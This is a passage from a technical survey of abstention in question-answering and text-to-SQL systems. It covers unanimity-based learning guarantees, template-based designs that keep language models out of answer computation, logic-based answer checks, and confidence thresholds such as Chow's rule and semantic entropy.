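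The researchers acknowledge that real English does not assign a fixed bag of predicates to each pair of words, so the proof does not apply to GeoQuery. The perfect score there is an empirical result. With no errors in 165 answers, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.8% at the 95% confidence level.

### How often a learner has to refuse

Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, studied learning programs that answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know". They called such a program *reliable* if it never gives a wrong "yes" or "no". A program that always says "I don't know" would be reliable, so they also required the program to be *useful*, meaning that with high probability it says "I don't know" on only a small fraction of inputs. Their program kept lists of all the formulas that fitted the examples and used a value only when every formula on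 a list gave that value. To keep the lists short, a teacher broke a complicated concept into simple ones and taught them one at a time.

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) presents KWIK, a framework that puts a fixed bound on the total number of times a learner may say "I don't know". Inputs arrive one by one, and an adversary may choose them. For each input, the learner must either predict accurately or say "I don't know". If it says "I don't know", it then observes the right answer, possibly with noise.

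For a finite family H and noise-free answers, the unanimity rule meets this requirement with at most |H| − 1 refusals. The learner refuses only when at least two remaining hypotheses disagree, so the right answer then eliminates at least one hypothesis, and never the true one. After |H| − 1 refusals, only the true hypothesis can remain.

Their example is a bar with n regular customers, one of whom starts a fight whenever present, unless a second one, the peacemaker, is there too. The learner has to predict whether a given group will fight. With ten customers there are 10 × 9 = 90 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so the learner refuses at most 89 times. If it only memorised the outcome for each group, it could refuse up to 1,024 times. It can also answer some questions before seeing any data. For example, if all ten customers are present, nobody fights, because the peacemaker must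 be among them.

The bound can be much worse for other families. Suppose the unknown rule is a conjunction of some of n possible conditions, such as "true if conditions 2, 5 and 9 all hold". A learner that may guess can answer "false" when unsure and will make at most n + 1 mistakes. A KWIK learner may need on the order of 2^(n/2) refusals, which is about a million for 40 conditions. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010), in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, study the intermediate case, where a learner may make some mistakes and also refuse some inputs.

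El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, analysed a setting closer to that of Khani and colleagues, in which the learner gets m training examples at the start and then no more feedback. They proved that for classification into two classes, no strategy that rules out errors with certainty can have higher coverage than the unanimity rule. They also showed how high that coverage must be. If the family F is finite, and training and test inputs come independently from the same source, then with probability at least 1 − δ

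coverage ≥ 1 − (1/m) × (0.693 × |F| + ln(1/δ)),

where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. (If there are fewer possible inputs than hypotheses, their number replaces |F|.) Applied to the bar with its 90 hypotheses, 1,000 training examples guarantee at least 93.5% coverage with 95% probability. With 100 examples the guarantee drops to about 35%. The formula requires test inputs to resemble the training inputs, a condition that the proof of precision did not need.

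Infinite families may have no guaranteed coverage. El-Yaniv and Wiener construct a case in which a straight line separates two classes of points lying on facing arcs. However many labelled points the learner sees, the region where all consistent lines agree touches each arc only at points already seen. The chance that a new input falls on one of those points is zero, so the learner refuses everything. This is a worst case, and the same rule does have guaranteed coverage if the inputs come from a finite mixture of bell-shaped (Gaussian) clusters. The rule is also easy to apply to straight-line classifiers. The learner adds the new point to the training data, first with one label and then with the other, and refuses if a line can separate the classes both times.

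### When the true mapping is outside the family

Everything above assumes that the family contains the true mapping. If it doesn't, the consistent mappings can all give the same wrong answer. Suppose a system treats single words as the units of meaning and learns from three examples: "city" gives {city}, "river" gives {river} and "largest city" gives {biggest, city}. In every consistent mapping, "largest" then contributes *biggest*, so "largest river" gives {biggest, river} when the right output is {longest, river}.

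An example containing "largest river" would expose the problem, because no mapping in the family would then fit the data. Li and colleagues note that their learner can detect this when it runs out of hypotheses. But a wrong family may fit all the data for a long time, and the learner will answer wrongly in the meantime. Li and colleagues left open how to adapt KWIK to a target outside the family.

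A designer can reduce the risk by choosing a larger family of mappings, though this usually leads to more refusals. The larger family was also the better model on GeoQuery. One predicate in the data appears in every output except those for questions with a proper noun. Only a mapping that allows negative numbers can represent this, by having each proper noun subtract the predicate.

Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011), in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, set a weaker goal for cases where no hypothesis in the family is perfect. Their learner only has to match the best hypothesis on the inputs it accepts. They proved that, under certain conditions, the share of inputs it must reject shrinks towards zero as the training data grow. The learner can still make errors on accepted inputs, and the exact strategy is hard to compute.

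The designer of an artificial test can make the assumption true. *SILICA* (2026), which tests how well systems learn unfamiliar languages, draws each invented language from a finite class that it discloses to the system under test. Its answer key follows the unanimity rule. If every language in the class that fits the evidence gives the same answer, that answer is correct; otherwise, the system should abstain. For each question that requires abstention, the test stores, as proof, two languages that fit the evidence but give different answers. The guarantee covers only the disclosed class, not all conceivable human languages.

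### Errors in the training data

A single wrong label can remove the true mapping from the consistent set. Khani and colleagues therefore assume a limit on the number of mistakes, where a mistake is one predicate wrongly added to or deleted from the training outputs. They keep every whole-number mapping that fits the data with no more than that many mistakes. This keeps the true mapping in the set, so precision remains 100%, but the set is larger and the system refuses more often.

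In the Ohio example, allowing for one mistake in the training data makes the system refuse an input it could otherwise answer. OH might not belong in the output for "cities in Ohio", and "Ohio" might contribute nothing, so "area of Ohio" could mean either {area} or {area, OH}. With three separately labelled copies of each example, the system could answer again, because a mapping that fitted one wrong copy would conflict with the two right ones, which is more than the one mistake allowed. This still requires knowing the maximum number of mistakes, and the guarantee fails if there are more than assumed.

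The shortcut with two random mappings fails here. When fractions are allowed and mappings need only fit approximately, any small enough change to a mapping is acceptable, so the mappings agree on nothing. The researchers therefore remove suspect examples first and treat the remaining data as free of errors. For linear functions of d variables, noise also raises the known bound on a KWIK learner's refusals from d to roughly d³, and the bound grows as the required accuracy gets stricter.

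Training data can be ambiguous without containing mistakes. Answers are easier to collect than queries, so a system might be given "area of Ohio" and the answer 44,825, but not the query that produced it. Because 44825 is also the zip code of Chatfield, Ohio, a query for that zip code would fit too. Khani and colleagues extend the method to such data by requiring agreement across every choice of query that fits.

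### Families as large as neural networks

Neural networks can fit almost any data, which is a serious problem for a rule that requires all consistent hypotheses to agree. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) reports that an image classifier with about 1.6 million parameters, trained on randomly assigned labels, reproduced all of them. It also proves that a simple two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labels to any n distinct inputs of d numbers each.

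Given n training examples and one new input, a network with 2(n + 1) + d parameters can reproduce all the training labels and assign the new input any label. If the family contains every network of that size, some consistent networks will disagree about any new input, so the unanimity rule always refuses. Yet networks often predict well on new inputs, so training must favour some consistent networks over others. The unanimity rule does not use that preference because nobody has proved that it always leads to the right network.

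Khosravani (2026), in *Selective Prediction from Agreement*, restricts the family by fixing the part of an image classifier that converts each image into a point in space, and considering only final layers whose scores change slowly from one point to the next. Suppose every permitted final layer scores a labelled image's class above all other classes by a margin of at least m, and the margin can change by at most L per unit of distance. Then every permitted final layer must assign the same class to any image whose point is less than m/L away.

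With labels for 50 of 10,000 test images, this rule certified between 14% and 80% of the images, depending on which 50 were labeled. Khosravani had already trained the fixed part of the classifier on a separate set of images, so the 50 labels were not the only source of information. The certificate also establishes agreement without guaranteeing that the label is correct. That guarantee requires some permitted final layer to classify the images correctly, and for real images there may be no such layer.

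### Agreement among samples from one language model

A common way to estimate a language model's confidence is to ask it the same question several times and check whether the answers match. All the samples come from one set of weights, so they show how strongly that model favours an answer, but not what answer other models that fit the training data equally well would give. The method of Khani and colleagues compares only two mappings, but it draws them so that if they agree, every mapping consistent with the training data agrees. No such result covers repeated samples from a language model.

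A model can give the same answer repeatedly and still be wrong. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, looked for errors that kept the same meaning across a model's default answer and 15 further samples. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of repeated errors stayed level or rose slightly. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared the same model weights with reasoning mode on and off. Reasoning made wrong answers rarer but more alike. On one set of mathematics problems, the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem matched rose from 30% to 49%.

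Comparing different models provides some of the missing information. Tan and colleagues found that, of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made the same error every time, Llama 3.1-70B consistently repeated that error on only 9.6%. Disagreement between the two would therefore expose many errors that sampling from one model misses. Agreement between them would still be weaker evidence than unanimity, because two models trained on much the same text may share a misconception.

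## Keeping the language model out of the step that produces the answer

A language model has neither PRECISE's fixed lexicon nor the restricted family of mappings that the unanimity rule needs, so neither guarantee applies to it. Wu proposes using a language model but limiting what its mistakes can affect. The model may influence which question the system answers, but never the value the system returns for that question. If the model misunderstands a request for phone sales, it may propose the wrong question, which the user can see and reject. It does not write the query or add up the sales.

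Wu led development of a system built this way at Apple between 2021 and 2024. Sales staff used it to ask questions in two languages about retail stores, and it ran in production for about two years.

### The four roles

Wu divides the system into a *shell*, where a language model may work, and a *kernel*, where it may not. Each contains two roles:

| Role | Input | Output | Duty | Language model allowed? |
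|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreter | The user's message and the state of the conversation | An updated state | Extract what is definite and leave the rest blank | Yes |
| Elicitor | The state | A message to the user | Choose what to ask next and phrase it | Yes |
| Grounder | The state | A question or an explicit failure | Never return an approximation | No |
| Compiler | A question | A query | Always give the same query for the same question | No |

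The grounder decides whether to refuse. It must be *total*, meaning that for every possible state it returns either an answerable question or a failure. Wu argues that a generative model cannot do this job, however accurate, because it cannot signal failure in a way the rest of the system can distinguish from an answer. Taken literally, this is too strong, since a developer can tell a model to output "no reading". But nothing guarantees that the model will do so every time it should, whereas a matching procedure fails automatically when nothing matches.

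The deployed system matched requests against a few thousand question templates. For the toy database of states and cities, a template might be "What is the population of [state]?" Each template specifies the types of value it needs, the table to query, the column for each slot and how to combine the results. Someone who knows the data makes these choices once, when writing the template.

To find a matching template, the system records which types of value the user has supplied. "How many Phone 12 did store A sell yesterday?" supplies a product, a property (sales), a date and a store, but no place. Wu writes this as the vector (1, 0, 1, 1, 1), where the 0 marks the missing place. The system stores the values in a separate dictionary. Once a template matches, the compiler inserts the values into a tree of query parts and writes the SQL from the tree.

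The system also chooses among the templates by comparing them with the wording of the request. It can choose the wrong one, and then only the user's confirmation can prevent a wrong answer.

### An answered request and a declined one

After each message, the interpreter updates the state. The system then takes the first of these steps that applies:

1. If the state contains a conflict, the system names the conflict and asks the user to resolve it.
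2. If the grounder returns a question, the system restates it and asks for confirmation. If the user agrees, the system compiles the query, runs it and phrases the result.
3. If the conversation is making progress, the system asks for a missing detail.
4. Otherwise, the system lists the nearest questions it can answer.

In one of Wu's examples, a user types only "sales". Nothing conflicts and no template matches, so the system asks for details. The user adds "phones, premium-tier stores, Riverton", which is enough to fill a template. The system asks whether the user means "What are the phone sales by premium-tier store in Riverton?" If the user says yes, the compiler writes the query and the database computes the figures.

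Another user asks about sales in two classes of store in Riverton, premium-tier and standard authorized. A store can belong to both classes. Suppose premium-tier stores sold 300 phones and standard stores sold 500, and both totals include the same 100 phones, sold by stores in both classes. Adding the totals gives 800 and counts those 100 phones twice, while counting each store once gives 700. The system detects that the classes overlap and asks the user to ask about one class at a time. A model that writes SQL might return either 800 or 700, and the user would not know which way it had counted.

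Wu describes this request as having no correct answer. Under the definition in *ABISS*, the request would be ambiguous rather than unanswerable, because 700 correctly answers one of its readings. A user who wanted that figure cannot get it from the system, so for that user this is an over-refusal.

The fourth step deals with requests outside the system's range. If a user asks for the mayor of Cleveland, a system built on the toy database could offer the city's population instead. This addresses the old problem of users who keep rephrasing questions about data the database doesn't hold. Wu's deployed system made such suggestions when users showed signs of dissatisfaction, such as repeated negative replies or a thumbs-down.

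### What the design guarantees

Wu lists four guarantees:

- No generative model produced the returned figure.
- Anyone can reconstruct the query from the confirmed question, without a log of what a model wrote.
- The remaining failures are refusals, which the user can see.
- The user has read the question, in ordinary language, before receiving the value.

The third guarantee depends on the templates being correct, and Wu acknowledges that a badly written one is a silent bug. Suppose the template "How many people live in [state]?" added up the populations in the Cities table. For Ohio, the system would return 1.28 million, the total for Cleveland and Columbus, instead of 11.8 million. The confirmation would not reveal the error, because it shows the question and not the query. The error would at least be the same every time, and correcting one template would fix it.

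Confirmation helps with some errors that PRECISE cannot detect. If a user asks for the population of Washington and means the capital, the system can ask whether they mean the state of Washington. Confirmation fails if the user agrees without reading, or if the restated question omits what matters. In financial reporting, a cost may have several values depending on the accounting basis. Wu considers a confirmation that leaves out the basis worse than none, since it gives false assurance. Yet one of Wu's own examples skips confirmation, and a user who asks for "phone sales in Riverton" immediately receives a figure for a particular date, although the request did not mention one.

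The wording of the reply is another weak point, because Wu allows a language model to phrase it. A model that writes the whole sentence could miscopy the number. The deployed system reduced this risk by using the confirmed question as a template and filling in the results. The guarantee would be strict only if a program inserted the number or checked it after the model wrote the sentence.

The design guarantees nothing about coverage. People must write each template, so the system's range grows only as fast as they can add new ones. But the designers can find out what the system covers by reading the templates, whereas they would have to test a learned system on sample questions.

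Wu argues for the design using one case study. The paper excludes all data on the accuracy, speed and use of the company's system. The team did not record how often the system answered directly, asked for details or suggested other questions. Wu says nobody has tested the central claim, that people are better served by failures they can see. A direct test would put the same questions to this kind of system and to a generative one, and count how many errors users noticed in each.

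The system's later history complicates that argument. The team trained a language model to write SQL, using questions and queries from the template system, but did not deploy it because they could not tell its correct queries from its incorrect ones. Near the end of the project, the team began replacing the template system with an agent, a language model that looks up names and dates with software tools and then writes its own query. The database still did the arithmetic, and the record of tool use made the agent's steps easier to inspect. But the agent could write a valid query for the wrong question, so by switching to it the team gave up the rule that no model may influence the returned value. Wu would now keep the kernel and put an agent in the shell.

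### Constrained decoding

*Constrained decoding* restricts the form of a model's output without restricting which question it answers. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and constrained decoding blocks tokens that would make the output invalid. *PICARD* (Scholak, Schucher and Bahdanau, 2021) applied the method to SQL by parsing the query as the model wrote it and rejecting invalid tokens at each step. It turned models with passable performance into the best systems of the time on two text-to-SQL tests.

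A valid query can still answer the wrong question. Suppose a user of the toy database asks, "What is the largest city in Ohio?" and the model writes:

`SELECT name FROM Cities ORDER BY population DESC LIMIT 1`

The query uses real tables and columns and runs without error, but it returns Chicago instead of Columbus because the model left out the condition that the city must be in Ohio. Wu likewise points out that PICARD can ensure that a query is valid for the database but not that it answers the user's question.

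Constraints can also remove a useful warning. Asked for the mayor of Cleveland, an unconstrained model might write `SELECT mayor FROM Cities WHERE name = 'Cleveland'`, and the database would reject the query because the table has no `mayor` column. If the decoder blocks "mayor", the model must write something else, perhaps `SELECT name`. The query then runs without an error and returns "Cleveland" as the mayor's name.

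Current tools for developers have the same limitation. OpenAI's Structured Outputs feature makes a model's response follow a schema, a description of the permitted fields and values. OpenAI's guide warns that the model will always try to follow the schema, which can result in hallucinations if the input is unrelated to it. If a developer defines a state field that permits the three states and a measure field that permits "population" and "area", the schema allows six outputs. The model then has to return one of those six even when the user asks for the mayor of Cleveland.

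OpenAI suggests instructing the model to return empty values or a particular sentence when the input does not fit the task. Every field in the schema is required, but a developer can allow a field to be null (empty). This lets the model abstain, but the model still decides when to do so. Safety refusals arrive in a separate field, so a program can detect them even though they do not follow the schema. The developer has to create an equivalent signal for inputs that have no supported reading.

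### Queries built from approved definitions

*GROUND* (Pillai, 2026) describes a system that checks the meaning of a query as well as its form. A language model writes the SQL, but it may use only business measures the organisation has approved. Each measure's definition includes a formula, the conditions every query must apply and the categories users may break the figure down by. "Service revenue", for example, counts only closed repair orders from retail customers that also meet certain other conditions.

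The model receives all the definitions, the permitted ways of joining tables and a rule stating which rows the user may see. It must return either a query or one of four kinds of abstention:

- a request for clarification;
- a rejection of an undefined measure;
- a rejection of an unknown table or measure;
- a rejection of an unsupported breakdown.

"Show customer lifetime value by dealer" leads to a rejection because the organisation has not defined customer lifetime value.

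If the model returns a query, a program checks it before the database runs it. The program looks for nonexistent columns and missing conditions, and checks that the query counts the right things. A repair order can have several lines, so counting lines would overstate the number of orders. If a check fails, the model receives a list of the problems and can abstain or revise the query, up to three times.

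Pillai compared this system with three simpler ones on 100 questions about an invented car dealership. All four systems used Claude Opus 4.8. The correct response was a query for 82 questions and an abstention for the other 18.

| What the model received | Correct results | Queries that broke the access rule | Correct abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database structure only | 0% | 78% | 89% |
| Retrieved descriptions of tables and columns | 0% | 53% | 72% |
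| Approved definitions | 50% | 35% | 89% |
| Definitions, access rule and checks (GROUND) | 95% | 0% | 94% |

The percentages for the access rule are shares of all 100 questions. GROUND was credited with 17 of 18 abstentions, one more than the version with definitions alone. In the remaining case, GROUND did abstain, but it rejected the request instead of asking for clarification. Most of its advantage therefore came from better queries rather than better decisions about when to refuse.

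Pillai concludes that only enforcement can ensure compliance with access rules. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of enforcement, because the other three systems never received the rule they broke. A fairer comparison would include a model that had the rule but no checks afterwards. GROUND's model revised its query on only 9 of the 82 questions, which suggests that most of the improvement came from giving it the right information. The experiment's design also partly explains the absence of violations, since the program that checked the queries used the same tests as the program that scored them.

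A second test asked 40 questions about real vehicle-safety data from the US government, and Pillai wrote the correct queries by hand. GROUND returned correct values for every question, compared with 68% for the version with definitions alone. This test is better evidence of accuracy because the correct queries did not come from the system's own definitions.

GROUND did less well on 40 questions designed to find its limits. Sixteen asked for plausible measures that the organisation had not approved and that were not on the list of measures to reject. Over three runs with each of four language models, no query broke the access rule or omitted a required condition. But with Claude Opus 4.8, GROUND used an invented measure on three of the 40 questions (7.5%) in every run. In one case, it wrote its own formula for year-over-year change, which passed the checks. The rate of correct abstention was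 86% with that model and 71% with Llama 3.3 70B, an older, weaker model.

In Wu's design, a request for year-over-year change would fail unless someone had written a template for it. GROUND can answer a wider range of questions because the model composes the queries, but it also relies on the model to detect that a measure is missing. On the dealership questions, it used about five times as many tokens as the simplest system and took 1.3 times as long.

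### Translating answers into logic

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a related tool, Automated Reasoning checks, which tests whether a chatbot's answer follows from an organisation's written policy. A language model first turns the policy into logical rules and variables, which people can review and correct. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, language models then translate each question and answer into logic, and a solver compares the translation with the rules. A solver is a program that determines whether logical statements can all be true together.

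Suppose the policy grants parental leave to full-time employees who have worked for more than 12 months. An employee says they work full-time and have been there for 18 months, and the chatbot tells them they are eligible. The translation contains two premises (full-time, 18 months) and one claim (eligible). The claim follows from the premises and the rule, so the solver returns "valid". The possible results are:

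| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Valid | The rules and premises prove the claim |
| Invalid | The rules and premises contradict the claim |
| Satisfiable | The claim could be true or false, depending on facts not stated |
| Impossible | The premises contradict the rules or each other |
| Translation ambiguous | The models did not agree enough on the translation |
| No translations | Some or all of the text does not fit the policy's variables |
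| Too complex | The input exceeds what the service can process |

The last three are forms of abstention. "No translations" resembles PRECISE's refusal of unknown words, except that a language model determines whether the text fits the variables. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* explains that the service returns its findings without blocking any answers, and the customer's application determines what to do with them.

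### Agreement between translations

The solver's result is only as good as the translation, so the service obtains several translations and compares them. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe the method. Each of k language models translates the text into premises P and a claim C. The confidence in a pair (P, C) is

confidence = (number of translations that imply "if P, then C" and do not rule out P) / k.

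The second condition is necessary because a translation that contradicts P would imply "if P, then anything", so it would count as support for every claim. The solver compares meanings, so two translations can agree even if they use different formulas. If two of three models translate an answer as "the visitor cannot enter" and the third as "the visitor can enter", the confidence scores are 2/3 and 1/3. By default, all three must agree, so the service would report this translation as ambiguous. It would also return the competing translations and a situation in which they differ.

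This combines both kinds of abstention. The solver applies a fixed rule, but the level of agreement is only an estimate of how likely the translation is to be right. The models may all make the same mistake, as can happen with repeated answers to ordinary questions.

An and colleagues tested the service on 563 pairs of questions and answers about written policies, three times each, making 1,689 decisions. Nobody had reviewed the logical rules beforehand. They measured *soundness*, which they define as the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals, and recall, the share of valid answers that the service approved. The table also shows results for three language models that judged the answers without translation into logic.

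| Method | Right approvals | Wrong approvals | Soundness | Recall | Precision of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 28.0% | 92.2% |
| Two of three translations agree | 191 | 14 | 99.2% | 16.9% | 93.2% |
| All three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 14.9% | 94.4% |
| All three judges agree | 366 | 30 | 98.2% | 32.4% | 92.4% |

The soundness figure of 99.4% reflects how rarely a request led to a wrong approval, not how often approvals were right. Of the service's 179 approvals, 10 (5.6%) were wrong. The researchers chose this measure because their customers wanted to know how likely any given request was to lead to a wrong approval. A service that approved nothing would score 100% on soundness, so the researchers also report recall.

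Requiring agreement removed 17 of the 27 wrong approvals, but also 148 of the 317 right ones. Precision rose by only about two percentage points, so much of the gain in soundness came from approving fewer answers. The judges made three times as many wrong approvals but more than twice as many right ones, so much of the gain in soundness over them also came from approving fewer answers.

Better rules can improve both measures. In a small test of 62 cases on Ryanair's refund policy, human review of the rules raised recall from 25% to 45.5% and reduced wrong approvals from two to none. For example, the service exposed a conflict between a general rule denying refunds to passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated and an exception for passengers denied boarding. It returned "impossible" when an answer relied on the exception. The reviewers had already used some of the test cases while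 correcting the rules.

A chatbot can also use the specific reasons for failure to revise its answers. On policies from six businesses, the share of answers that the service classed as valid rose from 9% to 46% after a language model revised them up to three times. Most of the increase came from answers that had left out a necessary condition. Revision helped less when the translation was ambiguous or absent, because the policy often lacked a variable or had two with overlapping meanings. These percentages are based on the service's own judgements, so they do not establish how many of the revised answers were right.

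Developers can also use logical checks while training a translator. *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) describes a system that translates English into linear temporal logic, a formal language for requirements about time, such as "every request eventually gets a response". The system rewards the model during training when its output passes a verifier, and uses the verifier again to filter output when it runs. Quansah and Bonnah say its reliability rests on logical guarantees instead of statistical confidence. However, a formula can pass a logical check and still misstate the requirement the writer meant.

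### Parts of the input that disappear

A "valid" result from Amazon's service covers only the parts of the text it translated. AWS gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If the policy has a variable for having a doctor's note but none for whether the note is genuine, the service might return "valid". It will probably list "fake doctor's note" as an untranslated premise, and AWS advises customers to treat such lists as a warning. PRECISE would refuse the whole input if "fake" was missing from its lexicon.

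Translating the logic back into English may not reveal the omission. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett translate a statement into logic, then back into English, then into logic again. If the two logical versions differ, their method tries to find and repair the faulty step. If they match, that is some evidence that the first translation was faithful. But if the first translation drops "fake", the English made from it will mention only a doctor's note, and the second logical version can match the first.

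## Refusing when confidence is too low

Amazon's service declines to rule on an answer when its translations disagree, because disagreement suggests that any one of them may be wrong. Many systems rely only on confidence estimates like this to decide when to refuse. This approach, called statistical abstention, needs no lexicon, question templates or restricted family of mappings, so developers can add it to almost any model. But these systems use a confidence score instead of checking structure and grounding, so an inaccurate score can lead them to answer inputs they should refuse or refuse inputs they should answer.

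### When a guess is worth making

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L points. If a candidate answer has probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is

p − (1 − p) × L.

Answering beats abstaining when this is above 0, which happens when

p > L/(1 + L).

With a penalty of 3, one wrong answer cancels three right ones, so the system should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. Penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 give thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, so with no penalty the system should always guess. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) points out that an examiner can create the same incentive without penalties by giving partial credit for abstaining. If abstaining earns 0.75 and an error earns 0, the system should again answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be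 right.

The rule goes back to C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that recognise printed characters. Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, described the best possible rule for rejecting inputs and showed how the error and rejection rates depend on each other. In the usual statement of Chow's rule, a right answer has a loss of 0, an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of c, and the system should answer when p is above 1 − c. This is the same rule in other units, with c = 1/(1 + L). *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, which corresponds to a penalty of 4 and a threshold of 0.8. The system answers whenever p is above 0.8, so its estimate of p doesn't have to be precise enough to distinguish 0.88 from 0.96.

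Chow's rule is optimal if the probabilities are known. A real system has to estimate them, and a bad estimate can put an answer on the wrong side of the threshold.

### Ten questions at four thresholds

Suppose a system answers ten questions about the toy database, with these confidences and results:

| Confidence | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
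| Right? | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no |

Applying the rule at each penalty gives:

| Penalty L | Threshold | Answered | Wrong | Coverage | Error rate among answers | Score | Score if it answered everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 3 | 100% | 30% | 7 | 7 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 8 | 2 | 80% | 25% | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 5 | 1 | 50% | 20% | 1 | −2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 10% | 0% | 1 | −20 |

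The rule gives the best score on average, but not on every sample. At a penalty of 3, a threshold of 0.85 would have scored 3 points instead of 1 because it would have excluded the wrong answer at 0.82, but nobody could have known that before seeing the results.

A *risk-coverage curve* shows the trade-off at every threshold by plotting risk, the error rate among the answers given, against coverage. Each time the threshold drops past another confidence, one more question is answered. For these ten questions, the curve stays at 0% until coverage reaches 30%, then jumps to 25% when the wrong answer at 0.82 is included. It falls to 17% at 60% coverage, jumps to 29% with the next wrong answer, falls to 22% at 90%, and ends at 30%. With thousands of questions, the jumps would be too small to see, and the curve of a useful score would rise fairly steadily from left to right. A perfect score would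 keep the curve at 0% up to 70% coverage, because seven of the ten answers are right, while a worthless score would give a roughly flat line at 30%.

Designers who cannot put a number on how harmful an error is can choose a point on the curve directly. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) analyses two ways to do so. One is to set a maximum risk and answer as many questions as possible. With a maximum of 20%, the system above could answer six of the ten questions. The other is to set a minimum coverage and make the risk as low as possible. With a minimum of 80%, the system would do best to answer nine questions, at a risk of 22%. Either way, the designer only has to move the threshold, not retrain the model. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, also describes training the part that answers and the part that rejects together, but keeping them separate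 lets developers use standard models.

### Ranking and calibration

A confidence score can be good in two different ways: it can rank right answers above wrong ones, and it can be calibrated.

A confidence score can rank every right answer above every wrong one and still be badly calibrated. Suppose a system gives 0.99 to every right answer and 0.95 to every wrong one, and half its answers are wrong. A threshold of 0.97 would separate them perfectly. But a designer who treated the scores as probabilities and set the threshold at 0.9, for a penalty of 9, would accept every wrong answer. Finding the better threshold requires a set of questions with known answers.

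Conversely, a system that gives every answer the same confidence can be calibrated, but its confidence can't show which answers are more likely to be right. If it gave 70% each time and was right 70% of the time, it would answer every question when the penalty for a wrong answer was 1 and refuse every question when the penalty was 3.

The risk-coverage curve depends only on ranking. If the system squared all ten confidences in the example, their order would stay the same and so would the curve, but a threshold of 0.5 would admit five answers instead of eight.

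Researchers often measure ranking with the *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance. In the example, the right answer scores higher in 15 of the 7 × 3 = 21 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the AUROC is 0.71. The *Brier score* measures both calibration and ranking. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. The ten answers have a Brier score of 0.18. Giving them all 70% confidence would match the overall success rate but result in a worse score of 0.21.

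### Token probabilities

The confidence score that takes the least computation comes from the model's own output. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it chose gives the probability of the whole answer. This product shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers often average over tokens instead. But an average can hide one bad choice, and one wrong column name is enough to make a query wrong. Somov and Tutubalina (2025), in *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems*, therefore score most of their models by the least certain token, the one with the highest *entropy*. Entropy is 0 when the model puts all its probability on one option and largest when it spreads the probability evenly.

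These scores can fail when developers fine-tune a model, meaning they train it further on examples of one task. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Text-to-SQL with Adaptive Abstention*, fine-tuned a model to pick the tables and columns that a question needs. Its token probabilities clustered near 1 whether its choices were right or wrong, so a threshold could barely separate the two.

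Token probabilities also mix uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording. A model may assign nearly all its probability to Paris as the capital of France but divide it among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris", so each wording is less probable than the answer they share.

### Agreement among samples

*Semantic entropy* removes the effect of wording. In Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, the model answers the same question ten times. Another program then groups the answers by meaning, placing two answers in the same group if each implies the other. If the groups have shares p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in its simplest version is

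−(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …).

In one of their examples, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes named the protein variant KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes G12D. If seven of ten sampled answers were one variant and three were the other, the entropy would be 0.61. Ten answers with the same meaning would give 0, and ten with all different meanings would give 2.30.

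Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of models and question sets, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed from the wording. They tested small and medium-sized models from 2023, such as LLaMA 2. Grouping answers by meaning can also go wrong. When a model gave the launch date of a broadcaster's digital service as "1998" and "1 October 1998" in different samples, the program counted these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer as doubtful.

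Checking whether two answers agree gave a similar benefit with newer models. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes a test in which models answered each of 4,326 short factual questions twice, judged whether their two answers were consistent, and abstained if they were not. With GPT-5, this reduced right answers from 49% of questions to 42% and wrong answers from about 44% to 14%. That raises the total score if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.23 of the credit for a right one.

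Because agreement cannot expose repeated errors, Farquhar and colleagues restrict their claim to errors that change from sample to sample.

### Stated confidence

A system can also get a confidence score from the model itself. One method shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and uses the probability of the word "True" as the score. In experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, this method had an AUROC of 0.698, though it seemed to improve with larger models.

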